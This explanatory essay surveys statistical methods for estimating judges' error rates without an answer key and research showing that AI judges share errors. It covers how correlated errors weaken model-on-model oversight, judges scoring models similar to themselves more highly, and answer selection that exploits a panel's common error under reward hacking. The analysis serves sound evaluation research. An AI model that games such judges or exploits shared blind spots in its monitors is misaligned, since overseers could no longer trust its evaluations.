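*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) needs only two tests because it applies both in two populations. Each population supplies three free frequencies, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population. The numbers match only if each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. The prevalences must also differ, because the method estimates the error rates from how the test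 results shift as the disease becomes more common. The tests must again be conditionally independent, and a further assumption must rule out the mirror-image solution. Hui and Walter suggest assuming that the established test does better than chance.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the comparison checks only missed cases. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the bases of two skin tests aren't obviously unrelated. If both tests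 reacted to the same harmless condition in healthy people, a check on people with tuberculosis wouldn't show it.

Suitable populations can be hard to find. Calvo-Urbano, Léger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, evaluated a test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in Senegalese livestock. They planned to treat slaughtered and living animals as two populations, but the prevalences were similar, so they pooled the animals and relied partly on earlier estimates. When prevalences are very different, the test may not work equally well in both populations. Walter and Irwig describe a study of schistosomiasis that allowed sensitivity to rise with prevalence, on the reasoning that infections are heavier and easier to detect where the disease is common. The same difficulty would arise in testing two AI judges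 on an easy batch of answers and a hard one. The share of wrong answers would differ, as the method requires, but the judges would probably also be worse at spotting mistakes in the hard batch.

### Estimating the answers and the judges together

It is easy to calculate judges' error rates from an answer key, and to make a good guess at the key from the error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that alternates between estimating the two when both are unknown. The algorithm starts with a provisional key, such as the majority verdict on each question, and calculates error rates from it. It then uses these rates to calculate how probable each answer is, recalculates the error rates with the probabilities as weights, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

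Suppose the judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% are each equally accurate on questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no, and that half the true answers are yes. Comparing the judges with the majority verdict gives accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%. These figures are too high for the two weaker judges, because their own votes helped to make the majority. When judge 1 disagrees with the other two, the majority verdict always counts judges 2 and 3 as right, but the estimates so far imply that they are right on only about 70% of these questions. The algorithm therefore counts each such question as 70% of a success for judges 2 and 3 and 30% of a success for judge 1. The next round of estimates is 88%, 82% and 72%, and later rounds approach the true figures. By then the estimated chance that the majority is right on these questions has fallen to 51%, because judge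 1's vote counts for nearly as much as the other two combined.

The algorithm estimates every judge's error rates, the prevalence and a probability for every answer. The error rates are maximum likelihood estimates, which make the observed verdicts most probable if the judges err independently. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to find them, but it can arrive at the wrong solution. If the first provisional key treats the majority as always wrong, the same steps lead to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the assumption that most judges beat chance lies in the choice of that key.

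The method also handles more than two possible verdicts, though the number of unknowns then grows quickly. In one of Dawid and Skene's examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Walter and Irwig count 60 error rates and three prevalences in that example, and warn that such estimates will probably be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

### Settling for less than independence

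Platanios and his co-authors also tried to do without strict independence. They treat the rate at which each group of judges errs together as a further unknown. Four judges then have 15 unknown rates but only 11 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method picks the one that minimises

Σ (e_A − ∏ eᵢ)²

Here e_A is the rate at which all judges in group A err together, ∏ eᵢ is what that rate would be if they erred independently, and the sum runs over all groups of two or more judges. The method chooses the solution with the least dependence that the agreement rates allow, subject to every judge beating chance.

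They tested this on NELL, a system that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "beverage". Its classifiers relied on different clues, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear near it. The three-judge formula's estimates of the classifiers' error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. With a fourth classifier added, the relaxed method's estimates were off by 0.5 points, and it ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. Half a point is a larger relative error in the several categories where the classifiers' error rates were below 10%. On a harder task, matching brain scans to the passages of a novel that people were reading, the relaxed method's estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 points with four.

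NELL's designers had tried hard to make the classifiers err independently, but pairs of them erred together roughly nine times as often as independence would predict. The relaxed method evidently worked despite this, but nothing guarantees that the solution with the least dependence between errors is the true one.

A single model can also take the place of three judges. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) considers a model whose input divides into three parts that are independent once the true label is known. The model scores every possible label on each part and adds up the scores. Using only unlabelled inputs, the method works out how the model tends to score each label on each part when a given label is true. It then estimates the model's risk, meaning its average loss, which can penalise a confident mistake more heavily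 than a hesitant one. The inputs may be very different from those the model trained on, as long as the three parts remain independent given the true label.

Steinhardt and Liang point out that if a model learns to recognise the digits 0 and 1, and the two digits then swap meanings, their method can't detect the change because the unlabelled images look exactly as before. The method therefore tries every way of matching labels to the patterns it finds and reports the lowest resulting risk, which they call the "optimistic risk". This risk equals the true risk only if the model's scores favour the correct labels on average, which is a form of the better-than-chance assumption.

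They also allow some dependence within a label. For instance, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, and the style affects all parts of the image. Independence then needs to hold only within each style, but the model has to respond differently to the different styles.

### When the equations give impossible answers

Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, avoids probability altogether and treats the test at hand as a puzzle in algebra. Three judges' verdicts form eight patterns, each with its own equation. For the pattern yes, no, yes it is

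f = θ · s₁(1 − s₂)s₃ + (1 − θ) · (1 − t₁)t₂(1 − t₃)

where f is how often the pattern occurs, θ is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, s is a judge's accuracy on those questions and t is its accuracy on the others. Independence here means that the judges' errors have exactly zero correlation on this particular test. If they do, the eight equations have exactly two solutions, the truth and its mirror image. Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the one in which the judges' accuracies have the higher total. This leaves room for a judge that does worse than a coin on one kind of question.

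In one experiment, three small neural networks labelled 20,000 US census records by whether the person had a job. Of these people, 2,000 had no job. The equations gave 1,776, and the majority vote gave 3,583. The networks' errors were almost uncorrelated because Corrada-Emmanuel had trained them on separate records and separate features, after trying about 100 ways of dividing the features. Measuring error correlation requires an answer key, so someone who has never had one can't use this design.

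When errors are not independent, the equations may produce an impossible answer, which signals that the assumption has failed. For three classifiers with correlated errors on another census dataset, the equation for θ had no real solution. In NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a demonstration for a software package that uses this method, three older models (Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo) looked for mistakes in 281 pieces of arithmetic reasoning, of which 84.3% were faulty. The equations gave a faulty share of 77.6% and an accuracy of 103.6% for Mistral on sound reasoning.

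The judges' errors were only slightly correlated. The trouble was probably that two judges were nearly useless, so a small departure from independence had a large effect. Gemini flagged 9% of the faulty pieces and 14% of the sound ones, while Mistral flagged 11% and 2%. Both were wrong on more than three quarters of the items. Most judges did not beat chance, and a majority vote would have called only 16% of the pieces faulty. Of the two solutions, the one with the higher total accuracy is still the right one here.

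The alarm can fail to go off when an estimate is wrong. On a further test of 1,000 census records, every estimate lay between 0 and 100%, but the equations gave a prevalence of 21% when the true figure was 40%. Corrada-Emmanuel also counts an irrational number as an alarm, because a proportion of 1,000 items has to be a fraction. That alarm went off on this test, but it also went off on one where the estimate was much closer, at 36% against a true 40%. Errors on a finite test almost never have exactly zero correlation, even when the judges have nothing in common, so this version of the alarm will go off for nearly every real panel.

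### Why a good fit does not confirm independence

All these methods depend on some form of independence, together with something that excludes the mirror image:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What identifies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agreement rates | How often each pair of judges agrees | One error rate per judge | Errors are independent across all questions, and most judges beat chance |
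| Hui and Walter | Results of two tests in two populations | Two error rates per test and two prevalences | Conditional independence, equal accuracy in both populations, different prevalences, and an established test that beats chance |
| Dawid and Skene | Every verdict of three or more judges | Error rates, prevalence and a probability for each answer | Conditional independence and a sensible starting guess |
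| Platanios and colleagues, relaxed | Agreement rates for every group of judges | Individual and joint error rates | The truth is the least dependent solution, and every judge beats chance |
| Steinhardt and Liang | Unlabelled inputs in three parts | The model's average loss | The parts are independent given the label, and the model's scores favour the correct labels |
| Corrada-Emmanuel | Counts of three judges' verdict patterns | Accuracies and prevalence, or an impossible value | Zero error correlation on the test, and the truth is the solution with higher total accuracy |

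The verdicts of three judges in one population offer little chance to test whether the judges err independently, because some values of the seven unknowns will usually reproduce the seven frequencies exactly even if they don't. With a fourth judge, there are six more frequencies than unknowns, so a statistician can check whether a model that assumes independence fits the data. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may have little power to detect dependence. A bad fit can also have other causes, such as judges who become more sensitive as they go along.

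Even a perfect fit with unlimited data would not show that the errors are independent. Suppose three judges are asked whether answers are correct but respond only to whether they are fluent. Each recognises fluency 90% of the time, and their errors about fluency are independent. Three quarters of the answers are either fluent and correct or clumsy and incorrect. Each judge is then right about correctness only 70% of the time. But any two of them agree on 82% of answers, and from this the three-judge formula gives an accuracy of 90%.

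The formula has correctly measured how well the judges detect fluency, but nothing in the verdicts indicates that the hidden property is fluency rather than correctness. Any number of additional judges of the same kind would also fit the model perfectly. Assuming that the judges beat chance doesn't help, because every judge in this example does. The relaxed method would also return 90%, because a solution with no dependence fits every agreement rate. It also wouldn't help to divide the correct and incorrect answers into fluent and clumsy ones, as Steinhardt and Liang divide the digit 4 into styles, because these judges respond the same way to a fluent right answer and a fluent wrong one.

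Walter and Irwig expect any correlation between judges' errors to be positive, since clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. The judges then agree more than independent judges would, so the estimated error rates are too low. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006), which derives explicit formulas for the three-test case, concludes that these formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

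Some statistical models allow for particular kinds of dependence, but someone has to choose which kind, and as the FDA warned, rival models can fit the data equally well. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found that the choice matters much less if the true status of even a small share of the patients is known. Without any such labels, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that the choice ideally be based on knowledge of how the tests work. Biology can supply that knowledge for an X-ray and a blood test, but for two language models the nearest substitute is to measure how often they make the same mistakes on questions with an answer key.

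## How far AI systems make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. On 10% of the questions all three are wrong together, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken source, and on the other 90% they err independently. For its errors to total 20%, each judge must get one in nine of those other questions wrong. Any two of the judges then agree at a rate of

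0.10 + 0.90 × [(8/9)² + (1/9)²] ≈ 0.82

If all the judges' errors were independent, they would agree on only 68% of questions. Because they agree more often than that, the three-judge formula gives an estimated accuracy of 90% for each judge.

The formula has measured how often each judge gives the verdict that all three lean towards, and that verdict is wrong on 10% of the questions. As with the judges who responded to fluency, it has not measured correctness. The judges' errors have a correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, but calculating this requires an answer key. If the shared verdict is treated as correct, the correlation is about 0.01, which is too small to notice in a test of 1,000 questions.

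The error is worst for people who rely on consensus. These judges are unanimous on 73% of the questions, and 14% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the judges were independent and each 90% accurate, about 0.1% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

The same 82% agreement also fits other amounts of shared error:

| Questions on which all three are bound to err together | True accuracy of each judge |
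|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 60% |

The formula returns 90% in every row, so each percentage point of shared error adds about one point to the overestimate. How much this matters for AI judges depends on how often they make the same mistakes in practice.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. One way to make a critical program safer is to have several people write it separately from the same specification, run all the versions, and take the majority output. When engineers calculated the safety of this method, they usually assumed that separately written versions would fail independently.

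John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable. But at least two failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than expected if they failed independently, and eight failed at once in two cases. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working alone made mistakes on the same ones.

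Language models, with their overlapping training text, have more in common than those students did.

### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models overlapped. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs.

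The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli borrowed a formula from survey research, where interviewing five members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never take the figure above 1/0.391, which is about 2.6. (The three judges in the invented example, with their correlation of 0.44, are worth 1.6 votes.)

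The majority verdict of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same error rates who erred independently, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if they had erred independently. When the real judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

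Changing how the votes were combined recovered little of the lost accuracy. Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which estimates the judges' error rates along with the answers, scored 70.7%, slightly below a plain majority vote. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires the answer key, reached 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which used the measured correlations to choose the weights, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

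Some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings, since 36 of the 51 pairs that the whole panel got wrong came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the answer key doesn't come from a vote, it was worth 1.99.

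### More capable models and more similar errors

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

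Even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. This is a weaker explanation for the agreement between some pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of any link between them.

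More accurate models also matched each other's errors more often, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend with a different measure, which compares two models' observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

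The measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they choose different options.

Part of this trend has an innocent explanation. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and the questions they still miss are increasingly trick questions or ones with an unusual convention or a faulty answer key. Two models that both reject a wrong key would count as making the same error. But anyone using one model to check another needs it to catch the mistakes that remain, and models can get worse at this even as they become more accurate. Suppose two judges each err on 20% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They are both wrong on 8.8% of items, so each misses 44% of the other's errors. If they improve until each errs on 5% of items, but the correlation rises to 0.6, they are both wrong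 on only 3.1%, yet each misses 62% of the other's errors.

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers in place of an answer key and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when it had missed them itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without a key, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

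Not every shared bias grows with capability. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 judges for a preference for answers padded with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration. The bias was strong in several cheap judges and absent in the best ones. So the errors that strong judges share may come less from an answer's style and more from misconceptions about its subject, which are harder to test for.

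### When every model is wrong

The average correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose two panels each have three judges, every judge is wrong on half the questions, and no two judges' errors are correlated. In the first panel, all three judges are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, split equally among the three possible pairs, so all three never fail together. In the second, exactly one judge is wrong on three quarters of the questions, split equally among the three, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter. Comparing judges two at a time would give the same results for both panels.

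Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measured joint failure directly for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong, so no vote among them, however weighted, could have been right. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a rate of 2.3%. The measured rate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but its entire 95% interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction.

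Failing on the same problem is less serious than giving the same wrong answer. If 67 models fail on a problem but give different answers, an overseer can at least see that something is wrong. *LLMs as a Jury*, a 2026 study of consensus among models, tested four models from different families. They never agreed on a wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems, but they did on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had learned. Open-ended questions allow many different wrong answers, but a judge asked whether an answer is correct can be wrong in only one way, so two judges that are wrong about the same answer always agree.

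AI systems can also make the same mistake because they interpret a task the same way. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three AI agents that had to settle a bet on whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three found figures in their documents that implied cuts of roughly $825 billion. But no document explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law, so all three voted for the wrong answer. *OSReward* (2026) found that the most common mistake among judges of AI agents that operate computers was to accept an unfinished task as a success. This mistake made up two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors.

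Comparisons can still be accurate despite some shared errors. In *Wrong Together* (2026), models simulated people's answers to surveys, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the models. About two thirds of that common part was the same in every country. An error that is the same in two countries makes both estimates wrong but cancels out of the difference between them. Similarly, a panel that overrates every system equally might still rank two systems correctly, though the findings on judges' favouritism are a reason to doubt that it overrates them equally.

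### Why a common error leaves no trace

Suppose three judges score an essay 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. The essay may deserve a 7, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or a 4, with errors of +2, +3 and +4. The scores and the disagreement between the judges are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this holds for a whole set of answers. Write judge j's score for an answer as q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Now choose any quantity h that varies from answer to answer, such as how confident the answer sounds, and move it from the errors to the quality:

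(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores. Correcting the judges' average harshness doesn't help, because h can average zero across the answers. The scores therefore fit both a panel that rewards quality and one that rewards quality plus confidence, whatever the number of judges or answers.

Disagreement shows only the errors that judges don't share. Let c be an error common to all J judges and u a separate error for each, with all of these unrelated to one another. Then

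variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

and c is missing from the second line. With five judges, a panel with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1 has a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2. A panel with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 has a disagreement of only 0.08 and an error variance of 1.02. The panel that looks ten times more harmonious is five times worse.

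Selection makes the common error more harmful. If a developer generates many answers and keeps the one that the panel scores highest, that answer will tend to be one the panel overrates. Averaging the judges' scores cancels much of their separate errors but leaves the common one, which then affects which answer is chosen. Afrin and Shihab tested this on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem from a small model. Panels of five judges still did better than single judges, choosing correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often and overrating their choices less. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores clearly chose better answers than a plain average, but the generator solved only 3% of problems, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

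### What the repairs assume instead

Since the scores can't reveal a common error, any method that claims to remove one must rely on information or assumptions beyond the scores. The simplest methods protect against a few bad judges. *RoPoLL*, for example, replaces the ordinary average with one that outliers can't shift far, and it tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. It doesn't help when the uncorrupted judges share a mistake, because the outlier may then be the only correct score.

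Medical statisticians have tried to model the dependence between tests' errors. The most direct way is to add, for each pair of tests, one unknown for how far they err together among the sick and another for how far they do so among the healthy. With three tests, this adds six unknowns to the original seven, but the data still supply only seven free frequencies. With five tests, there would be 31 unknowns and 31 free frequencies, provided that no three tests tend to err together beyond what the pairs explain. Chen's results for language models show that this assumption is risky.

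A simpler model supposes that patients differ in some hidden trait, such as the severity of an infection, that makes every test more or less likely to detect the disease. A single number can then describe how strongly the trait affects a test. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, traces this approach to Nandini Dendukuri and Lawrence Joseph, who needed informative prior beliefs about the unknowns to estimate the model. Sunkavalli also credits Paul Albert and Lori Dodd with showing that data may provide little information about such correlations. A model of AI judges that used question difficulty as the hidden trait, which is the natural choice, would miss most of the dependence. In Kohli's main experiment, difficulty as measured by human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

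*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models AI judges' scores with several hidden factors, one for quality and others for shared confounders such as length or fluency. It assumes that a few factors account for most of what the judges have in common, and that few direct links between particular judges remain once those factors are accounted for. These assumptions can be enough to separate the factors from the judges' individual noise, but they aren't enough to identify which factor is quality.

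*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), a later paper by two of CARE's authors, raises that objection. It considers a model in which two hidden features, quality and a nuisance, vary equally and affect the judges in different patterns. Swapping the features' labels leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited scores can't show which feature is quality. To tell them apart, Shin and Sala rewrite an answer so that its length or formatting changes while its content stays the same, have the judges score both versions, and treat any change in the scores as a sign of bias. The final score then gives less weight to the patterns of judgment that the rewrite shifted.

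They compared the methods on tasks with known labels, using 20 small open models as judges. These are the accuracies, with the better of CARE's two versions in each row:

| Dataset | Majority vote | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.7% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| LIAR2 | 67.8% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.2% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
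| MT-Bench | 60.0% | 59.4% | 62.4% |

Both repairs usually help, and the rewrites usually help more. But Shin and Sala used labelled validation data to choose which kinds of rewrite to apply and how strongly to correct for them, so the results don't show how well the method works without labels. The method also works only for biases that somebody has thought of, and only if the feature that triggers the bias can be changed without changing whether the answer is true. For example, a rewrite can remove bullet points, but not a false belief about chemistry that the judges share with whoever wrote the answer.

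Xu and colleagues found the same obstacle in a popular correction for judges who compare answers in pairs. The correction estimates each answer's quality together with the judge's preference for length, then subtracts that preference. But the predicted verdicts stay the same if the quality of every long answer is raised and the preference for length is lowered by the same amount. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data didn't favour any split between quality and preference over another, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The software still produces an estimate because it starts by assuming, among other things, that quality is unrelated to length. The correction helps when that is roughly true, but it removes real differences in quality when longer answers are better. Showing the judge the same content at two lengths solves the problem, for the same reason that Shin and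 Sala's rewrites do.

Another approach uses anchors, outside measurements of quality such as a set of human ratings. Random noise in a single anchor can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. When they tried two models from different families as anchors, the anchors' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they were least useful where there was no answer key.

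Sunkavalli's estimator allows the anchors to share the judges' error to some degree. It assumes that a judge's score is quality plus one common error plus separate noise, and that an anchor's score is quality plus some fraction of the same common error plus noise. Let K be the covariance between two judges, meaning how far their scores rise and fall together, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

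variance of quality = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Suppose quality and the common error each have a variance of 1, and both anchors contain half the common error. Then K is 2, M₁ and M₂ are 1.5 and P is 1.25. The formula gives 0.25/0.25, or 1, which is the correct variance of quality even though neither anchor is free of the common error. If one anchor contains the full common error, as the judges do, the formula becomes 0/0. If instead a second error, also with a variance of 1, affects judges and anchors equally, the formula gives 2 because the result includes the variance of that error. This could easily happen if the human raters and the models all score confident writing too highly.

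Sunkavalli calls the assumption of a single common error "untestable" but offers checks that can detect some of the ways it fails. In simulations with 500 items, the check for judges who respond unequally to a second hidden factor detected a strong violation 91% of the time, a moderate one 23% of the time and a mild one 4% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. A check for extra error shared by all the judges but not by the anchors detected it 6% of the time with 500 items and 16% with 2,000, and became dependable only at around 10,000. If all the judges use the same prompt template, no statistic computed from the panel alone can separate the template's effect from the common error.

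The checks did work on real data, where they rejected both a panel of three human raters and a panel of six AI judges. When Sunkavalli applied the estimator to the AI panel anyway, with artificial anchors whose correlations with the common error were set at 0, 0.4 and 0.7, it returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible. So far no real panel has met the conditions for using the estimator.

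### Does diversity help?

Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors only modestly. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation averaged about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Chen found that the gap between same-developer and different-developer pairs was 0.07 on a mixed set of questions and 0.02 on a harder set. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that mixing model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim.

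Replacing a judge with a different one may not reduce shared errors, partly because the new judge may be less accurate. Two judges who each err on 10% of items, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, are both wrong on 4.2% of items. If one is replaced by a judge who errs on 15% of items but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.26 with the other's, both are wrong on 4.3%, so the loss in accuracy cancels the gain in diversity. When Chen compared groups of similar quality, the diverse group beat repeated answers from a single model.

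Using models with different training data might reduce shared mistakes more than using models from different developers, but these studies compare existing models, whose training text overlaps to an unknown extent. On the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. These two factors leave most of the 42% average rate unexplained. Earlier work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, studied reward models, which score answers during training. Panels of reward models worked better when their members already differed before the final stage of training, though all members still shared some failures.

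The case for diversity of method is stronger in principle, because judges that work differently have less reason to make the same mistakes. But their methods must differ in the part that causes the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five language models with a differently built model that applies written grading criteria. On one set of student essays, the differently built model made 12 confident errors, each time giving the lowest grade. In 10 of those cases, all five language models also gave the lowest grade. This may be because all the judges read the same criteria, and the wording pointed to that grade even though the human graders had chosen another.

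The result of running a program's test suite, or of measuring whether a predicted material conducts electricity, depends on the program or the material and not on how anyone describes it. These checks can still be wrong, but there is no reason to expect them to be wrong about the same items as a language model that reads a description. Many such checks exist for code, but few exist for research plans.

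## What contradictions prove, and what consistency does not

Checking for logical contradictions works on research plans as well as on code. Two statements are complements if exactly one of them must be true, as with "this plan will finish on time" and "this plan will not finish on time". A system that accepts both has made a mistake, and an observer can tell this without knowing anything about the plan. The check requires no assumptions about how judges err or what they want.

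Such a weak assumption narrows the possibilities only a little. Suppose a system judges 100 pairs of complements and contradicts itself on 12 of them, by accepting both statements or rejecting both. Each of those 12 pairs contains exactly one error. Each of the other 88 contains either no errors or two, because a system that accepts the false statement also rejects the true one. So between 12 and 188 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, and the system's reliability is between 6% and 94%. With no contradictions at all, the range would be 0 to 100%.

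### Checking one system against itself

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then test whether the system's answers are related in that way.

Fluri and colleagues' clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, so no person can reliably judge whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations before and after these changes. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions.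 In one of the worst cases, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. Even a beginner could tell from that difference that at least one of the two evaluations was badly wrong.

Random testing can miss rare failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures when they used an evolutionary search for positions that maximize inconsistency as when they sampled positions at random.

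Passing such tests is much weaker evidence of reliability than failing them is of unreliability. A forecaster that answered "50%" to every question would give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, and its answers would never change when a question was reworded. Improving on one test also does not always help with another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious violations of the adding-up rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious disagreements between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is long outdated, and they treat this result as only a small piece of evidence. But a developer can test only a finite number of rules, and a system may satisfy those and break others.

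### Contradictions that two systems share

When one model checks another, the errors that matter most are those that both make. Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as the share of false claims that both systems accept. If the systems accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is what the correlation adds. Calculating either requires an answer key. To get a figure without one, Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement, for instance "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and ask each system about the two separately. Four outcomes are possible:

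| False claim | True claim | Without an answer key, this looks like | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Accepts | A consistent answer | Right on both |
| Accepts | Rejects | A consistent answer | Wrong on both (a "flip") |
| Accepts | Accepts | A contradiction | Wrong on one |
| Rejects | Rejects | A contradiction | Wrong on one |

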